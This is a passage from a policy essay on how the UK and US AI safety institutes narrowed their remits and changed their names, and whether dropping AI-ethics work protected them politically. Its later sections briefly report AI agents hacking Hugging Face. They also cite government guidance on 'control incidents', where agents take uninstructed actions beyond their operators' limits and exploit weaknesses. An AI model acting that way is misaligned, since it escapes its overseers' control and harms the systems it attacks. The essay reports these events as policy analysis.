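The founding paper also contains an argument for narrowing. It said that the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing, and that only governments could run tests related to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. Thousands of academics can study whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, but very few people can legally test whether it gives good advice on nerve agents. A government with a limited number of machine learning experts could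 reasonably assign them to the nerve agent tests.

Kyle could have used this argument but mostly did not. His letter said that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, for which he offered no evidence, and that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. That growth is a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking, but it is a reason to stop working on bias only if the institute could not do both, and he did not say that it couldn't. The founding paper had expected the institute's areas of interest to expand as it grew.

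The first sign is therefore mixed. The case for specialisation existed before the pressure, but the minister who narrowed the remit did not rely on it.

### Where the work on bias went

Kyle's letter is better evidence of specialisation than the press release, because in it he at least identifies where the work would be done. But neither scheme was a replacement for what the institute had planned. As Kyle described it, the Fairness Innovation Challenge helps people develop remedies for bias. It does not examine the newest models from OpenAI or Google. Neither scheme has an obvious connection with freedom of speech.

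AI assurance could cover bias, and the government continued to develop it. *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025), a September press release from Kyle's department, DSIT, included plans for an AI assurance profession with a code of ethics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. But assurance is largely a market, and an auditor will usually check only what the customer has paid for. A company that buys hiring software may pay an auditor to find out whether the software leaks personal data and never ask whether it rejects too many older applicants.

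In July 2026, the month he became prime minister, Andy Burnham broke up the department that Kyle had put in charge of bias. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the culture department took on misinformation and online safety, and the government's equality office moved to the housing ministry. The fact sheet does not say who is responsible for bias in AI. The work may still be continuing, since a short summary leaves out many programmes and Kyle's schemes may have moved with the teams that ran them.

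Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up for other reasons. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that spreading the old department's work over three others would make it harder to coordinate. Biased software, for example, needs coordination because it involves equality law, AI policy and whichever department buys the software, and each department could easily treat it as a second priority.

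The institute was never a regulator, so it could not have ordered an employer to reconsider a rejected applicant, and British discrimination law applied to employers before and after the change. But the government did give up its plan to have its own experts test the most advanced models for bias, in some cases before release. Kyle's two schemes, as he described them, did not include such testing, so they covered only part of the dropped work.

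### What the institute did next

The institute did not lose money after the change. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, says that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. That is roughly eight times what its American counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years of the current budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The increase followed a summer of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and those incidents probably did more to persuade the Treasury than the institute's use of the word "security".

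The institute has also attracted skilled people, although it pays less than private companies. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

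The AI Security Institute still researches more than weapons and hacking. Its website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. On the site, the institute also says that it works to understand the impacts of advanced AI as well as its capabilities.

The persuasion study is some evidence that work on society survived, but it is weaker than it looks, because the founding paper had listed persuasion both as a societal impact and as an ability that criminals or hostile states might misuse. A security institute can study persuasion for the second reason alone. A biased hiring program is harder to describe as a security problem because it has no enemy behind it, whereas a propagandist could use a persuasive chatbot against a country.

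Work on loss of control clearly survived. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee.

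The following table compares the subjects in the 2023 list with what happened to them.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Priority | Kept, with more emphasis |
| Loss of control | Priority | Kept |
| Persuasion | Priority, listed twice | Kept, with a large study |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Priority | Dropped; Kyle pointed to other schemes |
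| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named in the list | Added, with a new team |

The last row matters most for the argument about separation. Fraud and sexual images of children harm people now, and neither is a catastrophe in this field's sense. The images are also a content harm. So the government removed some present harms from the institute's work and added others, rather than limiting it to catastrophic risk as many separationists would have wanted.

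The new boundary is defensible because fraud and child abuse are crimes that the Home Office has to deal with, while discrimination by an employer is usually a matter for a tribunal. But the government's stated reason was severity, which cannot explain the boundary. An algorithm that wrongly denies thousands of people their benefits may do more damage than many frauds. An American conservative would find the boundary easy to accept, but almost any interior minister would want it too.

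Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" causes a further problem for his defenders. If it was true, and the institute had done little on bias, then dropping bias freed hardly any staff for other subjects, and the sentence about bias and free speech would have been meant mainly as a message. If it was false, the institute gave up real research, which makes specialisation a more natural explanation but means ministers misdescribed the change. Which is right depends on how much bias research the institute had under way in early 2025, and the official statements conflict even on whether bias had been a priority.

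The announcement looks more like capitulation than the institute's later conduct does. The government dropped a subject using its opponents' language, gave a vague reason, and explained where the work would go only after critics asked. But the researchers kept most of their old agenda, got more money, and told the prime minister things his American allies did not want to hear.

### What it cost in trust

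Nobody has measured whether the change made British civil society trust the institute less, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's reaction suggests it may have. In 2023 the government named the Ada Lovelace Institute as a group whose work the new institute would build on, and in 2025 one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's directors publicly asked whether a plan still existed. Such groups can still support the institute's other work, and neither Birtwistle nor Dudfield objected to testing for bioweapons.

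AI Now, an American policy research group, had a different worry. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), by the group's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, did not mention bias. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might examine the military use of frontier models, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would declare unsafe systems fit for use. She wanted the checks kept separate from partnerships with industry. On the day of the change, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its chatbot Claude in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, but ministers now had one more reason to want Anthropic's models to do well in the institute's tests. If the institute yielded to companies, rather than to politicians, its work on catastrophic risk could suffer directly.

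The government can widen the remit again without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build the British assurance industry, for instance by developing its open-source testing software into a common standard. They say this would take a "conscious political decision to widen its mandate". Since Kyle had assigned bias to AI assurance, such a decision could involve the institute again in the subject it gave up.

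The remit now matters outside Britain too, because Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for them to discuss, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham's four principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. None mentions discrimination. If the institute's standards follow these principles, other governments will be working from a narrower idea of AI safety than the one Britain published in 2023.

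## Whether a new name buys lasting political protection

Supporters of separation accept that it may lose them allies and divide related research, but they expect political protection in return. The trade is worthwhile only if that protection lasts through changes of officials and government and a rise in public attention. An obscure office with a friendly minister can look safe for years because none of these things has happened yet.

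A body can also survive but lose its budget, director, freedom to publish or influence over decisions. The American AI Safety Institute is a good test because the government has renamed it twice, removed bias from its mandate, and then had to deal with serious AI incidents.

### Three names in three years

In March 2025, two months after Trump took office and while the institute still had "safety" in its name, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Officials had dropped the safety label along with the ethics labels, as separationists had feared. They may also have disliked "safety" for its own sake, as Vance's speech in Paris a month earlier suggests.

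The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security", but gave no examples. CAISI was to be industry's main contact in the government, test models under voluntary agreements, examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, and resist burdensome regulation by other countries.

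Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His list left out bias and privacy, but it also left out loss of control. The closest he came to mentioning it was a reference to covert, malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Separationists had wanted an institute that dropped bias to concentrate on catastrophic risks, but on paper the centre kept misuse and dropped loss of control, which was half of what they cared about.

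The centre's third name came from a presidential order on 29 September 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. By mid-October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

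| Name | Adopted | Reason officials gave | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | To evaluate emerging risks and address known ones | Broad, including discrimination and privacy |
| CAISI | June 2025 | To stop "censorship and regulations" from limiting innovators | Weapons, cyberattacks, foreign systems, help for industry |
| CAISSI | Autumn 2026 | "Super intelligence" better describes what AI can do | Almost unchanged |

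Observers disagreed about what the first change meant. Chris MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was optimistic. He thought the institute's core mission would continue under the new name, and that this reflected support from lawmakers in both parties, industry and the public. A month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) partly supports both readings. It described a centre that would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

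In May 2026, NIST also took "Safety" out of the name of the institute's research consortium, which had about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST still uses the word "bias" in the name of one of the consortium's six new task groups, "Bias Effects". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, that group works with a research agency for the intelligence services on problems such as misinformation, leaks and flawed reasoning, so that analysts can use language models. This work would do little for someone rejected by a landlord's software.

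### What the institute kept and what it lost

The institute survived the change of government in January 2025 under its old name and has existed under one name or another since, so MacKenzie's reading has some support. A year after the first renaming, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre was still testing frontier models and had some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. It concluded that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

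Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, a fraction of its British counterpart's budget. It also has no power to make companies or other agencies act on its findings.

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, so he was unlikely to be seen as a Biden appointee. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since then.

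In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross wanted security agencies to have more say over testing. Some of his colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Under the order, the National Security Agency evaluates new models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

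The halt was not complete. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. In October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, also published guidance on AI agents that escape control. But the public could no longer see most of the centre's testing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

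Control then moved closer to the president. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials, who said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would soften or suppress findings that industry disliked. Others thought being near Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

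The centre's record on lasting protection is therefore poor. It lost two directors and much of its independence when officials changed, and the White House tightened its control as public attention rose. The centre has not yet faced a change of government under either of its new names, so it is still unclear whether a new name would protect it through one.

None of the reported reasons for this treatment involved bias. The objection to Burns was his former employer. Cairncross wanted to control the testing himself. David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI "czar", warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down. A separationist can reply that the centre would have fared even worse as the AI Safety Institute, and might have closed in 2025. That is possible, though it can't be tested. If so, dropping "safety" from its name and bias from its work would have kept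 the centre open without letting it do its job undisturbed.

Congress offers some support for the new name. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thought this was too little and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

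It is hard to credit the new name with the unanimous vote, because a Senate committee had approved a similar bill in 2024, despite Cruz's attack, when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute. That bill did not become law, and the whole Congress had not voted for the body under either name.

The same committee session in June does suggest that narrowing can help at this stage. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a different bill to let NIST study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she even offered the amendment, and she gave up. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but nobody should assume he would accept an amendment. A subject that one party dislikes can evidently endanger a bill, though here the subject was the environment, not bias.

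### The campaign against "woke AI" after the renaming

The quarrel over "woke AI" continued after June 2025, which suggests that it was not about the institute's remit. Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, Trump signed his order against woke AI in federal purchasing. A year later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* fact sheet (2026) still listed the order among his achievements, describing it as a ban on federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

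The administration was still interested in bias. It had removed one kind from the institute's work and made avoiding another kind a condition of government contracts. NIST's new agreement with its research partners had similarly dropped fairness and added ideological bias as a concern. An institute may still have to deal with officials who want to know whether a model is unfair to conservatives, even if it stops testing whether the model is unfair to Black applicants.

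The order also gives the government a say over what models may express, an issue separationists had hoped to keep apart from catastrophic risk. A company that wants its model in federal offices has to satisfy officials about the model's politics, and a reputation for safety does not protect the company from accusations of political slant.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's public arguments for regulation have mostly concerned catastrophic risk, but in October 2025 Sacks accused it of spreading fear to capture its regulators and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through laws in Democratic states. The following month, Anthropic published a method for measuring whether Claude treats left-wing and right-wing requests even-handedly, along with scores for Claude and its competitors.

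This did not stop the insults. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge suspended that order in March, but the dispute continued. Burns lost his job at CAISI in April because of it, although he no longer worked for Anthropic.

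In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks. Lutnick lifted the ban after the company, in his words, addressed the government's security concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The concerns may well have been real, because Anthropic had considered Mythos too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers and business friends, in which CAISI's tests of the model seem to have mattered little. The ban is therefore weaker evidence of political hostility than the events of February and April.

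Anthropic is an imperfect test of separation. Surveillance is a traditional concern of AI ethics, and a strict separationist could argue that the company should have kept quiet about it. Anthropic also paid for campaigns to regulate AI, which would have made it enemies in any case. But the dispute over autonomous weapons was about human control of dangerous systems, which is close to the centre of catastrophic-risk safety. A company that gave way on that subject to avoid being called "woke" would have protected its contracts by giving up some of its safety goals.

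The meaning of "woke" had also changed. In 2024 critics used "woke AI" to describe the Gemini pictures, but by 2026 Trump was using "woke" for a supplier that refused the military's terms. Anthropic could measure and publish Claude's political balance, but not control what its opponents meant by the word.

### Two offices that changed their names

Renaming has failed elsewhere too. The State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked propaganda by foreign governments and terrorist groups. Republicans accused it of helping to censor conservatives at home, and Congress let its legal authority expire in December 2024. The department moved staff and work into a new office, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed that office in April 2025, less than four months later. He publicly described it as the former Global Engagement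 Center and repeated the charge of censorship.

The University of Texas at Austin had a similar experience with its diversity office. A state law banned such offices at public universities from January 2024, and the university turned its Division of Diversity and Community Engagement into the Division of Campus and Community Engagement. In March the law's author, state senator Brandon Creighton, warned universities that changing titles was not enough. The university closed the division in April, and about 60 people reportedly lost their jobs.

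In both cases the opponents objected to what the office did, and they knew where its staff had gone. A new name could not satisfy them, and it let them also accuse the office of hiding. Catastrophic-risk groups that dropped the word "safety" but kept asking for the same laws would invite the same accusation from opponents of those laws.

CAISI is an imperfect comparison with the propaganda office and the diversity office, which chose their new names while under attack. Lutnick, a member of the hostile administration, renamed CAISI himself, so he had a reason to defend it as his own. A name that critics impose may protect a body better than one it picks for itself, though CAISI's critics then get to choose its remit too. Examples of failure are also easier to find than examples of success, because a renamed office that survives does not make the news.

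### What opponents objected to in September 2026

How much separation protects AI safety work depends on what its opponents object to. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", with outside monitors, government involvement and eventually cooperation with other countries, including China. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

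The Dossier, a pro-Trump newsletter, published a fierce reply. It accused the "doomers" of wanting an AI cartel in which high compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors. It called their plans for international oversight a United Nations for AI and a second Paris climate agreement, and complained that they wanted America to disarm while China did not. It also attacked the movement's donors, singling out Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to Kamala Harris and an early investor in Anthropic.

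The Dossier collected similar remarks from more powerful people. Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed effective altruism. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "made up".

The table sets these complaints beside the earlier ones and asks whether a clean break with AI ethics would answer them.

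| Complaint | Who made it | Would a break with AI ethics answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bodies enforce progressive views on bias and speech | Ted Cruz in 2024 | Mostly yes |
| The institute's director had worked for Anthropic | White House, April 2026 | No |
| Testing could slow down new models | Sacks, June 2026 | No |
| Large companies want rules that shut out small ones | Vance and The Dossier, September 2026 | No |
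| Safety advocates want international control of AI | The Dossier | No |
| Effective altruists and Democratic donors run the movement | Michael and The Dossier | No |
| The danger is invented | Huang; Trump, who called it a hoax | No |

Only one of the seven complaints is about bias and speech. A simple explanation is that opponents attacked what safety advocates were asking for at the time, which in September was a slowdown. A separationist could say instead that the charge of wokeness disappeared because the movement had kept its distance from AI ethics. That explanation fits less well, because Trump had used the word against Anthropic seven months earlier.

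Most of the remaining complaints concern policies that the cause may not be able to give up, which in the terms of the "Second Cause" essay are load-bearing politics. People who think AI could escape human control usually want outside testing and some agreement with China. Whatever these advocates think about hiring software, opponents will call the testing a burden and the agreement a surrender.

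Separation gives up allies who would make some of the complaints easier to answer. AI Now and other left-wing critics share Vance's suspicion of the big companies and say that Silicon Valley wants to write its own rules. A campaign for outside audits that included such groups, unions and churches would be hard to present as a plot by Anthropic and OpenAI. A narrow movement that depends on a few donors connected with effective altruism is much easier to accuse of being one. Drafting also matters, because a law that applies only to the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act would, cannot shut out small ones by burdening them.

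### Names and events

Some evidence seems to support a link between names and political protection. By October 2026 the White House had adopted the term "super intelligence", created a task force on AI risks, and obtained voluntary safety promises from the leading companies. A year and a half earlier, the vice president had dismissed AI safety in Paris. Someone who looked only at the labels might conclude that the subject became respectable once the government stopped calling it safety.

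The timing suggests that events, rather than the new name, changed the administration's policy. The AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and the administration kept its hands-off policy for the next ten months. Then Anthropic announced Mythos. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and both Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) and ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) identified Mythos as the apparent reason. ABC Color also mentioned Sacks's departure from the White House in March, after which the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took leading roles in AI policy.

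CAISI kept the same name while the administration ignored the centre's subject, then expanded its testing, then removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website, and then stopped its reports. The name therefore cannot explain why the treatment changed, though it might explain something more general, such as why the centre still existed in 2026.

Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of their AI institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, and both dropped bias from the institutes' work. Afterwards the British institute gained money and influence, while the American one, CAISI, lost its directors and its independence. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Budgets, staff and the attitudes of the two governments explain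 the difference better than the new names do.

Loss of control returned to the American centre's work in the same way, after a real incident. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. They also advised companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. This guidance was much closer to what worried safety researchers in 2016 than anything in Lutnick's statement.

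Trump's Super Intelligence Force also came in response to pressure from lawmakers and AI executives, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to examine matters such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" is weak evidence that catastrophic risk has won official acceptance. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and many who use the word fear that such a system would end humanity. Trump's order applies the term to everything that federal law already counts as AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he chose it to reflect the "promise" of the technology and its "limitless opportunities". He also told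 reporters that the word "artificial" reminded him of fake news.

The renaming has still been thorough. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, NASA planned to replace the old term in four phases and expected the change to break some of its software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programmes.

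The new usage could even harm work on catastrophic risk by making "superintelligence" less precise. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. If officials use the same term for a spam filter, the sponsors of such a bill will have to spend time explaining what they want to ban. Safety researchers had the same problem when the meaning of "AI safety" broadened, though this time the government broadened the term.

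Trump's renaming was also an attempt to change public opinion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that he thought AI had a branding problem, and cited a poll in which 79% of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models. Six weeks after the order, the Associated Press still described growing public anxiety about AI agents out of control. That description is an impression, not a measurement, but if a president who controls every federal website cannot calm the public by changing a term, a small advocacy movement should not expect much from changing its own.

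Events moved opinion much faster. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Democratic pollster David Shor published figures showing that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could kill everyone, quotes the figures in his newsletter, thezvi. About 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after Shor's questions mentioned the risk from China.

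These numbers may overstate voters' concern, because asking about a danger makes people think about it. Mowshowitz himself doubted whether the full shift would remain after correcting for how much attention voters pay. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The rise also came within days of a dramatic news story and may fade.

According to an observer quoted by Mowshowitz, almost every senator at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents understood the Hugging Face attack and wanted new laws and stricter liability. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican from Missouri, displayed a slide about the attack. The observer sympathised with the witnesses, and a single hearing involves few senators. Still, it seems unlikely that Hawley would have ignored the attack if the witnesses had belonged to groups that also worked on bias.

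One detail in Mowshowitz's account favours a distinct message about extinction. Casar, a progressive Democrat, took up the issue after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book did not need to mention hiring software to persuade him. But Casar went on to work with Sanders, who has many other causes that the "Second Cause" essay would call hobby politics. In this case, a narrow argument worked without requiring a narrow choice of allies.

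Separation may therefore protect best when few people are watching. In a committee that gets little attention, a word in a bill's title or an amendment on the environment can decide whether members object. After an attack by AI agents or a much-publicised resignation, politicians respond to the event and to what advocates want done about it, and the title matters much less. If this is right, separation is weakest in the third part of the test, when public attention rises. The evidence is a handful of cases, and the advantage in committee might be worth having if public attention stays low for a long time.

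A statute would protect the centre better than a new name. Obernolte's bill would authorise money until 2032, three years into the next presidency, and abolishing the centre would then take a vote of Congress. Congress could also require the centre to publish and limit the White House's power to dismiss its director. Statutory protection can still lapse, however. The Global Engagement Center had a statute, and it closed soon after Congress declined to renew it.
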